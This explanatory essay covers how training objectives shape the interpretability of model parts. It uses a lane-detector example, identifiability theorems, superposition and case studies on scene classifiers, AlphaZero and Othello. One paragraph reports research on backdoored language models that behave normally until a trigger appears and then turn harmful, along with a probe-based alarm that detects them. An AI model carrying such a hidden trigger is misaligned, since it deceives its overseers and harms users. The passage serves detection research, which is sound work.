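# How training objectives shape whether the parts of a learned model are interpretable

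## What it means for a part of a model to stand for a fact

Interpretability research studies which quantities a machine-learning model computes between input and output, and what, if anything, those quantities correspond to in the world. This is difficult because engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the model's millions or billions of numbers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

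Engineers have some control over what each part of a model does. They can train the whole model for its final output, train individual parts for separate tasks, or write parts by hand. Whether specifying more of a model helps people understand more of it depends largely on what "understand" means.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent. They may mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, which Lipton called simulatability. They may mean that people understand the training algorithm well enough to prove that it settles on a unique solution. Or they may mean that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which he called decomposability. A lane-finding program with ten thousand clear rules would be decomposable but too long for anyone to simulate.

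Whether a model is trained as a whole or in pieces matters mostly for decomposability, a notion Lipton advised against accepting blindly. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. So what one part seems to represent, such as the effect of vaccines, can depend on the other parts of the model.

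### A lane detector and three ways to get one

Take a driving system that turns a camera image into a steering command. It is a model, meaning a function with adjustable numbers (its parameters) that maps an input to an output. Call the image x, the parameters θ and the resulting steering angle ŝ. To train the model, engineers collect images together with the angle s at which a human driver was holding the wheel, and they choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Squared error would do:

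L(θ) = average of (ŝ − s)² over the training images

Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* illustrates the idea with tic-tac-toe: start with a random strategy, change a handful of its moves at random until the new strategy beats the old one, and repeat. Gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, replaces the random changes with calculus. For every parameter it computes how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly, and then it moves all the parameters a small step downhill:

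θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of those slopes and η sets the size of the step.

A part is any piece of the model that someone can examine separately. It can be a neuron (a unit that computes one number), a layer of neurons, a whole module, or a named variable in a program. It can also be a direction in activation space, which is a particular weighted combination of the activations, the numbers that the neurons produce for a given input. Suppose the driving system contains a lane detector, a module that takes in the image and outputs d_L and d_R, the distances in metres from the centre of the car to the left and right lane boundaries. It passes these two numbers to a steering module, and they form the interface between the two parts. If d_R is larger than d_L, the car is too far left and should steer right, so a crude steering module could be the single line ŝ = k(d_R − d_L), with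 positive angles to the right.

A discussion under John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) raised the question of where such a detector comes from. A commenter suggested asking whether a model was produced by optimising the whole for accuracy, by optimising pieces for local accuracy (such as a lane predictor), or by human engineering. The commenter thought these differences were real and might come with large losses in performance.

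Under end-to-end training, engineers adjust the detector and the steering module together to reduce the one loss on the steering angle. If φ stands for the detector's parameters and d for its two outputs, the slopes that change the detector come from the chain rule:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂ŝ · ∂ŝ/∂d · ∂d/∂φ

The correction arrives through the steering module. The true position of the lane appears nowhere in the formula.

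Local training uses a loss that depends on the detector's own output and not on the steering angle. Someone measures the true distances d_L\* and d_R\* for each image, or marks the boundaries by hand, and gradient descent reduces (d_L − d_L\*)² + (d_R − d_R\*)².

With human engineering, a programmer writes down what people know about lanes, namely that the markings are bright, narrow, roughly parallel, and painted on a flat surface. The program looks for such lines and uses the camera's height and tilt to convert their position in the image into metres. People can also specify only part of the rule. Deciding that the detector must pass exactly two numbers to the steering module is human engineering of the structure, even if gradient descent then sets every weight.

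That last arrangement is already a mixture, and the commenter thought that most practical systems do some of each. The proportions also shift over time. According to pnote.eu's *Rest in pieces*, a personal newsletter, Tesla's driving software began with a lot of hand-written C++ and moved towards neural networks.

### Four grades of correspondence

Whichever way the detector came about, one can ask how well it matches the fact that people take it to stand for. The match comes in grades:

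1. Named: the part has the fact's name.
2. Readable: a small model, trained for the purpose, can recover the fact from the part.
3. Exact: the part's value is right, and it carries nothing else.
4. Used: the rest of the model uses the part as that fact, so that changing the part's value has the effect on the output that a change in the fact would have.

Naming a part of a model does not make the part stand for the thing named. Wentworth's example is a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the sprinkler, either of these makes the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Every calculation would come out the same if the words were replaced with random strings, even though the diagram looks very easy to interpret. The same structure could model how room temperature and exercise affect his sleep. An ordinary software bug can also leave a part named but unreadable.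 If the variable lane_left never gets updated and stays at its default of 1.8 metres, no analysis of it will recover where the lane is. Whether labelled models are nevertheless easier to interpret than neural networks is a separate dispute.

A variable can make a fact readable without representing it exactly. Suppose the lane-position variable equals minus three times the true distance. Anyone who fits a line to a few hundred examples will find the conversion, so the fact is readable even though the value is wrong. Suppose instead that the value is correct to the nearest ten centimetres, but its later digits change with the brake lights of the car ahead. The lane position is still readable to within a few centimetres, but the variable also carries information about something it is not named after, which researchers call leakage. A steering module could brake or swerve because of that information.

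Wentworth describes success for a neural network as having a neuron that "robustly lights up specifically in response to trees". "Robustly" means that the neuron's value is right whenever there is a tree, in winter as well as summer. "Specifically" means that it doesn't light up for anything else. Wentworth rightly concedes that much depends on "robustly" in subtle ways. For example, a lane detector that depends on white paint may be exact on every dry road in the test set and wrong after the first snowfall, so a claim of exactness is only as strong as the range of conditions tested.

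A part can be exact and still have no effect on what the model does. Suppose engineers trained the detector locally and its distances are right, but the steering module also receives the raw image and has learned to follow the car in front. Shifting d_L and d_R by half a metre would not move the wheel. A steering module might also use the distances for something other than the car's position. Their sum, d_L + d_R, is the width of the lane, and narrow lanes are more common in towns. The module might use a small sum as a sign of being in town, turn the wheel more gently there, and get the car's position from elsewhere. Changing the two distances would then change the steering, but for a reason unrelated to where the lane boundaries are.

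This is why the definition of "used" requires a particular effect. Let x be an image and x′ an image of the same scene with the lane moved over. Suppose we run the system on x but replace the detector's output with its output for x′. If the rest of the system uses the two numbers as the lane's position, the steering angle should be close to the one the system gives for x′ itself. In the case of the car in front, the angle doesn't change, and in the case of the town, it is wrong.

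People often confuse whether a part carries the right information with whether the rest of the model uses it as that information. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It holds that an internal state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing and the system can exploit the information. Being able to exploit information is a weaker requirement than using it. The steering module that follows the car in front could have exploited the lane distances, even though it didn't use them.

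The top grades are not strictly ordered. Barez and colleagues describe a direction in language models' activations associated with refusing requests. Researchers can strongly raise or lower the refusal rate by changing activations along this direction, without first showing that it carries only refusal. For a module such as the lane detector, though, the goal is normally for it to carry only lane information and for changes to it to affect behavior.

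### Probes, interventions and sparse dictionaries

A probe is a small model trained to read a fact from another model's activations. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) describes the method, which is to collect examples that vary in the quality of interest, record the model's activations on them, and train the probe on those activations. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of an English–French translation model. If a probe on the first hidden layer can tell whether the input was English or French, that layer carries information about the language.

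A successful probe does not show that the model uses the fact, since later layers may never use the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's activations even though the model's output was a hallucination. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the fact, as word frequency is with part of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) documents how researchers have read more into good results than this, taking them as a sign of the quality of a representation, or of how readable or extractable its information is.

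A powerful probe may compute a fact itself instead of reading it from the model. A large enough network, trained on the raw pixels of the camera image, would find the lane, but nobody would say that the pixels represent the lane's position. Barez and colleagues report a more extreme result from Sutter and colleagues (2025), who found that with a complex enough mapping, even a randomly initialised network can appear to implement any causal model the researcher chooses. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, usually linear ones, and compare them with a baseline. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed using the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on random labels. If the probe does only slightly better on the real labels, its own capacity could explain the result. Failure is ambiguous too, as *Toward Transparent AI* points out, because the probe may have been too weak to recover a fact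 that is there.

For some purposes, it is enough that a fact can be read from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input and then turn harmful. The researchers took the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and scored new inputs along that direction. A triggered input outscored an untriggered one more than 99% of the time, although the questions had nothing to do with the trigger. The researchers attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. The method therefore works well as an alarm in these models, but its success is rather weak evidence that any part of the model stands for danger.

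To find out about use, one has to intervene, which means changing the value of a part and observing what happens to the output. The lane test above is an instance of activation patching, which copies a value over from a run on a different input. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activations. Amnesic probing erases: given activations h and the direction w that a probe has learned, it removes whatever lies along w,

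h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

and if the model then does much worse at its task, the erased information probably mattered.

Interventions are better evidence of use than probes are, but Barez and colleagues list several ways they can mislead. Erasure can leave some of the fact behind or damage related facts. If performance does not change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere; a driving system with two internal estimates of the lane's position could lose one and steer as before. A change in the output is also inconclusive, since an intervention can disturb several things at once or act through a pathway the model does not normally use.

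Both tools require a guess about what to look for. A sparse dictionary is for cases where nobody has one. It is a set of directions, usually several times as many as the activations have dimensions, chosen so that a sum of just a few of them approximates any given activation: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations while reducing

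‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term penalises the total size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. People or automated pipelines then collect the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and name the direction.

A direction's name is a hypothesis, and the inputs that activate the direction most strongly don't reveal every way the name can be wrong. One known failure is absorption, in which a general direction stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific direction is active instead. For example, a direction named "lane marking" might be zero for every dashed yellow line, and someone who trusted the name would wrongly conclude that the system had not detected those lines.

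## Why training on the final output leaves the meaning of parts open

End-to-end training adjusts the lane detector without ever checking whether its two numbers are distances. This leads to a short argument that such training leaves the meaning of parts open:

1. The loss depends only on the model's final output.
2. Many different arrangements of parts give the same output for every input.
3. So the loss is equal for all these arrangements, and it cannot favour the one that people would understand.

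Many arrangements of the parts can produce the same output, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose the car is l = 1.2 metres from the left line and r = 2.4 metres from the right one, and the steering module computes (r − l)/2 = 0.6. The detector could instead pass a = 2l + r = 4.8 and b = l + r = 3.6, and the steering module could compute (3b − 2a)/2 = (10.8 − 9.6)/2 = 0.6. Because 3b − 2a equals r − l for every l and r, the two systems steer identically on every road. Yet neither a nor b is the distance to a line. b is the width of the lane, and a doesn't correspond to any familiar quantity.

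The same trick works with any invertible matrix M if the numbers at the interface are multiplied by M and the next part begins by multiplying by M⁻¹. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Applying a random M to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives a model that behaves identically, but each number in the embeddings now means something else.

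How much harm this does depends on how close a correspondence one wants. The distances can still be calculated from a and b, since l = a − b and r = 2b − a, but anyone who took a for the left distance would be off by 3.6 metres. Raising a alone by 0.1 would change the steering as if the car had moved ten centimetres to the right.

The detector could also pass the single number 0.6. Steering depends only on the difference between the distances, so passing both would not lower the loss. But a car 0.9 metres from the left line and 2.1 metres from the right one also gives 0.6, so no probe could recover the distances from that number.

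Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, turns the argument into a theorem. He writes a model as f = c ∘ h, where h maps the input to an internal representation and c, the head, maps the representation to the output. A property of the representation follows from the model's behaviour exactly when every permitted pair (h, c) that produces f has the property. To find a pair without it, one can often append some extra quantity q(x) to the representation and have the head ignore it:

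h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u)

If q is whether the car ahead is braking, the steering stays the same, but a probe on the detector's output will now detect brake lights.

Engineers can restrict which pairs are permitted. Sevetlidis gives the example of allowing only one-to-one heads, which here means a steering module that never gives the same angle for two different detector outputs. If shadows on the road then left the steering unchanged, one could infer that they left the detector's output unchanged too. This would settle what the detector carries, but the detector could no longer pass on the two distances. Any two scenes with the same steering angle would need the same detector output, so the output could only be a renumbered version of the angle.

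### The theorems, their assumptions and what restores an answer

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so even an unlimited number of tosses would not be enough to determine μ.

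Independent component analysis (ICA) has the same problem in a form closer to neural networks. It tries to recover statistically independent hidden quantities s from observed mixtures x = f(s), for example to separate signals that overlap in every recording. If f is linear and the hidden quantities don't follow a normal distribution, ICA can recover them, except for their order, sign and scale. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that if f can be any nonlinear function, there are always infinitely many solutions.

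A construction that Darmois published in 1952 shows why. Given two observed quantities, x₁ and x₂, the construction keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its percentile among all cases that have the same x₁. The percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and the percentile determine x₂. Any observed quantity can therefore be treated as one of the hidden ones. With the lane distances, one could pair l with the percentile of r among images with the same l, or pair r with the percentile of l among images with the same r. In either pair, the two quantities are independent and together keep all the information. The construction assumes that observations are separate draws with no order in time.

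In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result about disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one number in it. If there are two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The same images could be generated from either z or f(z). A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and unlabelled images alone are not enough to determine which set of factors is real.

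They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

Both theorems concern unlabelled data, so neither covers a driving system that learns from steering angles. They are still relevant because independence is a fairly natural extra requirement for a model's parts, and even adding it leaves the meaning of those parts open.

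More information can close the gap. Hyvärinen and colleagues review three kinds:

- Time. If each hidden quantity depends on its own past, then independence has to hold between one quantity now and another at any earlier moment, which rules out the percentile trick.
- An extra observed variable, such as the country or the stretch of time that a measurement comes from, which changes how the hidden quantities vary. Independence then has to hold within every group. One proof of this kind needs more groups than hidden quantities, and it recovers each quantity only up to a function of itself (in the simplest models, only its square).
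- A limit on the mixing function. Hyvarinen and Pajunen obtained a unique answer up to rotation for two quantities by requiring f to preserve angles, along with some other assumptions. One can easily overdo this: if f must preserve lengths as well, it has to be linear.

Labels also help a model recover the hidden variables. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) shows that, under assumptions about how the data arise, ordinary classifiers recover them up to a linear transformation. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out how many dimensions the representation needs. They assume that the label probabilities depend on the hidden variables through a linear map followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They write n′ for the number of independent directions on which the labels depend. If the representation has at least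 n′ dimensions, the best representation is linear in the hidden variables, apart from a component that the final layer ignores. With fewer dimensions, the best one is generally nonlinear. In their test with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at two, four and six dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at eight and ten.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to read facts off a model with a linear probe, but the change from l and r to 2l + r and l + r was also a linear transformation. The count n′ also suggests that a steering angle determines little about the two distances, since the angle depends on a single combination of them.

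The results also assume a model that fits perfectly, whereas a trained network only ever fits approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output probabilities are nearly the same but whose representations are very different and related by a nonlinear transformation.

### What breaks the tie

Some aspects of training other than the output loss favour particular arrangements of a model's parts. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes individual neurons different from other directions in activation space, so they form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Word embeddings and a transformer's residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) have no privileged basis, so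 there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of either to mean anything.

The ReLU rules out some arrangements of the lane detector but not others. The car's offset (r − l)/2 needs two ReLU neurons, one for each side, because a single neuron would output 0 for every car too far to the right. The mixtures 2l + r and l + r pass through unchanged, since both are positive whenever l and r are.

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights or activations to the loss. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squares of the two numbers at the interface, and something else fixes their overall scale so that the network can't just shrink everything. The penalty is 1.2² + 2.4² = 7.2 for the distances and 4.8² + 3.6² = 36 for the mixture, so it favours the distances over this mixture. But rotating the pair doesn't change the penalty, so the squares of (l + r)/√2 ≈ 2.55 and (r − l)/√2 ≈ 0.85 also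 add up to 7.2. The ReLU rules out this rotated pair, because its second number is negative for a car on the right. If l and r can take every combination of positive values, the only rotations and reflections that always keep both numbers positive are the ones that leave the pair unchanged or swap its members.

Zhou and Klindt prove a general version of this. They assume that the network has exactly as many neurons as there are hidden variables, and that the hidden variables are never negative and follow an exponential distribution within each class. They also assume that activations are non-negative and as small as possible at a fixed variance. Under these assumptions, each neuron's activation equals one hidden variable times a positive constant. In simulations with ten random seeds, networks with a ReLU slowly converged to this arrangement. Networks without a ReLU kept mixing the variables,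 as did networks trained on hidden variables spread over a sphere.

A different penalty can select a different arrangement. The sum of absolute values, for example, is 3.6 for the distances and about 3.39 for the rotated pair, so this penalty selects the rotated pair. Apart from scale, that pair is the width of the lane and the car's offset. People can understand those too, perhaps more easily than the distances, but this is luck, because the penalty and the data determine the arrangement regardless of what people find natural.

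The optimiser also matters. By the chain rule, the correction that reaches a detector output is proportional to the weight the steering module gives it, so an output with weight zero gets no correction and can stay as its random starting weights left it. With plain gradient descent and no nonlinearity at the interface, rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run. Adam, a popular variant that scales the step for each parameter separately, lacks this symmetry. Neither method has a mechanism that favours parts people would recognise. Sevetlidis lists the optimiser's bias among the things that could produce structure in a representation, but he excludes it from his theorem.

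### Superposition with two features and one neuron

Limited capacity also favours some arrangements over others, often ones that make neurons harder to interpret. A network with few neurons can drop a feature (a property of the input, such as a horse on the road) or make several features share a neuron. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

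Elhage and colleagues study it in a network small enough to analyse by hand. Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and tries to rebuild it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by its importance. Suppose there are two equally important features and a single neuron, and each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S.

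One choice is W = [1, 0], which uses the neuron only for the first feature. The network then reconstructs that feature perfectly, and its best output for the second feature is always that feature's mean, p/2. The loss is the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

The alternative is W = [1, −1] with b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network rebuilds the features as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the second feature is present, with value 0.7, then h = −0.7 and the output is (0, 0.7), which matches the input. Errors occur only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Each estimate is then off by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, so the loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

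Sharing the neuron is better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, meaning that each feature is absent more than about 43% of the time.

| Sparsity S | Loss with one feature dropped | Loss with both sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 99% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

At 90% sparsity, sharing the neuron between the two features is better as long as the second is at least about 6% as important as the first. The shared neuron then has no single meaning, because a positive value indicates the first feature, a negative value indicates the second, and zero can indicate neither or equal amounts of both.

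Elhage and colleagues show that representing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile without the ReLU, which lets a network filter out much of the interference. They also trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network gave each of the two most important its own dimension and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a similar network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, in which superposition again grows with sparsity.

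Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their model themselves, and they warn that it is very unclear what generalises to real networks. Their results still suggest that the facts at risk are those relevant to few images, so horses and overturned lorries are good candidates for sharing. Lane distances are poor candidates because they are relevant to almost every image.

Superposition also does less damage to directions than to neurons. Zhou and Klindt show that if at most k hidden variables are active at once, and no combination of up to 2k of them cancels out in the compressed representation, the originals are uniquely recoverable. That is a theoretical reason for sparse dictionaries to work. (In the one-neuron example the two features can cancel, and it works for single features only because they are never negative.)

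### An absent guarantee and the case for convergence

The underdetermination argument shows that readable parts are not guaranteed, but a trained network may still have them. The effects of ReLUs and penalties show that training doesn't pick among arrangements at random, so even if unreadable arrangements vastly outnumber readable ones, it doesn't follow that training will almost certainly end in an unreadable one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly concedes that real data may have structure that the disentanglement theorem ignores, and that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. Whether networks trained end to end contain readable parts is an empirical question.

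One reason to expect recognisable parts is that most useful models perform more than one task. If the driving system must also warn when a wheel comes near the right-hand line, it is no longer enough for the detector to pass on only 0.6. The more tasks a model has, the fewer facts it can discard without doing worse at one of them. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with Wentworth, is the stronger claim that the world itself makes certain summaries useful to almost any learner, so different learners, including people, end up with many of the same concepts.

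The forum post *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues that specialised modules in a network should settle on consistent formats because they have to cooperate. It gives the example of a customer who orders sculptures from an artist by number, which works only if "1" means the same sculpture every time. If there are too many sculptures to number, they need a more structured message, such as how many people to depict and with what expressions, and the meaning of each entry must again stay fixed. If the post is right, someone who decoded one format in a network could read everything that passes through it.

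A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of a MySQL database engine doubted that working systems need clear modules. His example was a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in the inner loop of almost every query. Another commenter replied that the function is a small part of the codebase and that its comments divide it into five phases. The reply seems fair, but even if stable formats are universal, they don't guarantee readable parts. The pair 2l + r and l + r is a stable format, yet it is hard to read. The post compares the task to learning an unfamiliar programming language, which more or less concedes the point.

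*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that networks converge. As vision models and language models get larger, the ways they measure the distance between items become more like each other. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that models are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality.

How well this holds up depends on how similarity is measured. Neighbour overlap counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in two models' activations, while global measures such as centered kernel alignment compare the whole pattern of similarities. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged the original evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that the size of the models and the way researchers combine scores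 across layers can inflate similarity. When they corrected for this using scores from shuffled data, the trend largely disappeared in the global measures but survived in neighbour overlap. So larger models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match over many layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. The safest conclusion for now seems to be that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close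 together.

Even complete agreement about the distances between items would not determine what individual neurons mean, because rotating all of a model's activations preserves those distances but changes what each neuron responds to.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the model reproduces it up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it matches the hidden quantities behind the data. They prove that inner layers are nearly statistically identifiable, up to rotation, if the model's outputs are identifiable and the later layers don't distort distances much. If 1 + L bounds the distortion, the possible error is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is about 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1.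 ICA can then remove much of the remaining rotation, and in experiments they found near-identifiability in existing pretrained models.

The steering module fails their condition because it maps infinitely many pairs of distances to each angle. Nelson and colleagues need a further assumption about how the data arise to get from statistical to structural identifiability. Even if ten training runs all produced the same two numbers, those numbers could be 2l + r and l + r rather than l and r.

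## What has been found inside networks trained end to end

Researchers have found many recognisable facts inside networks trained only to produce a final output. Usually they have shown that a fact can be read from the network. Less often, they have also changed the part that carries the fact and seen the output change as expected. Some networks give the right answers without containing the facts people expected, or contain them in an unfamiliar form.

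### Objects in scene classifiers

In an early example, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels named the scene but none of the objects in it. Each unit in the network produces a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. The researchers showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, with the relevant regions marked, and asked them what the regions had in common and which ones didn't fit.

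In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated moderately (0.54) with how often the object appears in photographs, and much more strongly (0.84) with the number of scene categories for which that object is the most informative. So training seems to have produced detectors mainly for objects that help with the final answer.

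Zhou and colleagues also deleted pieces of photographs one at a time, always choosing the piece that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs and the bookcase in 96% of bookstore photographs. This shows that the network's answer depends on the bed in the picture, but the bed might not affect the answer through the units that people labelled "bed". Testing that requires changing the units themselves, which Bau, Zhu and colleagues did in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020). When they switched off the few units most important for one kind of scene, the network became much worse at recognising that scene but stayed about as good at recognising the others.

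Sixty top images say little about how a unit behaves the rest of the time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the crowd workers with a measurement. They collected images in which people had marked the location of 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole objects. For each unit they kept only the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the places where a concept was present:

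IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

A unit counted as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two areas of equal size need to overlap by only about 8% to reach it (0.08/(2 − 0.08) ≈ 0.04). Other thresholds gave different numbers of detectors but ranked the networks in the same order. The counts are therefore useful for comparing networks, but they are not evidence that any unit detects its concept exactly.

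Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, and the rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Later layers can undo such a rotation without changing any output, so the loss does not distinguish between the two arrangements, as the underdetermination argument holds. Something else must have favoured the original one, plausibly the privileged basis that a ReLU creates.

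The number of detectors also depended on training details and layer width. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised the scene classifier's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but left it with far fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation while it learns. Three runs from different random starting weights ended with similar numbers of detectors. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

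### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The scene classifiers learned from categories that people had chosen, which might explain why people recognise what is inside them. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network predicts good moves and the result of the game from the position of the pieces, and a search procedure uses those predictions.

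McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in the network. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised the probes for using many of them. As controls, they trained the same probes on the raw board and on random targets. They measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

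The most impressive result was that a probe could recover the total evaluation score of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote its rules for judging a position. The probe achieved an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, after 64,000 of a million training steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate, but they did badly on several facts about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be partly because of the penalty, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces to keep track of. Threats and material imbalance were most readable in early layers and much less so later, which suggests that the network uses them as intermediate steps.

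McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search will look further ahead. AlphaZero's search works differently, so its network has to account for some of this itself. The probe was therefore reading a quantity close to Stockfish's score but not quite the same.

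McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation, so they show that the concepts can be read from the network but not that the network uses them. They also explain why an intervention would be difficult. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, changing whether the opponent can capture the queen also changes whether the king is in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network in a state it never encounters in play.

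Some of what AlphaZero learned has no human name. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network and had four top grandmasters study positions that illustrated them.

### The Othello board

A model trained on the board game Othello provides much stronger evidence that a network uses what it represents. In Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from only the list of earlier moves, written as squares such as A4 or H6, without being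 given the rules or a picture of the board.

The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed one of the four opening moves from the training data, and with it a quarter of all possible games.

"Emergent World Representations" trained probes on the activations of a GPT model that had learned to predict Othello moves, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer. Two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The same two-layer probes were wrong about 26% of the time on a randomly initialised model, so the probes weren't simply computing the board themselves.

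Li and colleagues then ran the lane test from the first section with a disc in place of a lane. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The model passed the test, averaging 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

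#### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained to tell black from white. Li and colleagues had concluded that the board representation was inherently nonlinear because they had probed for the disc's colour.

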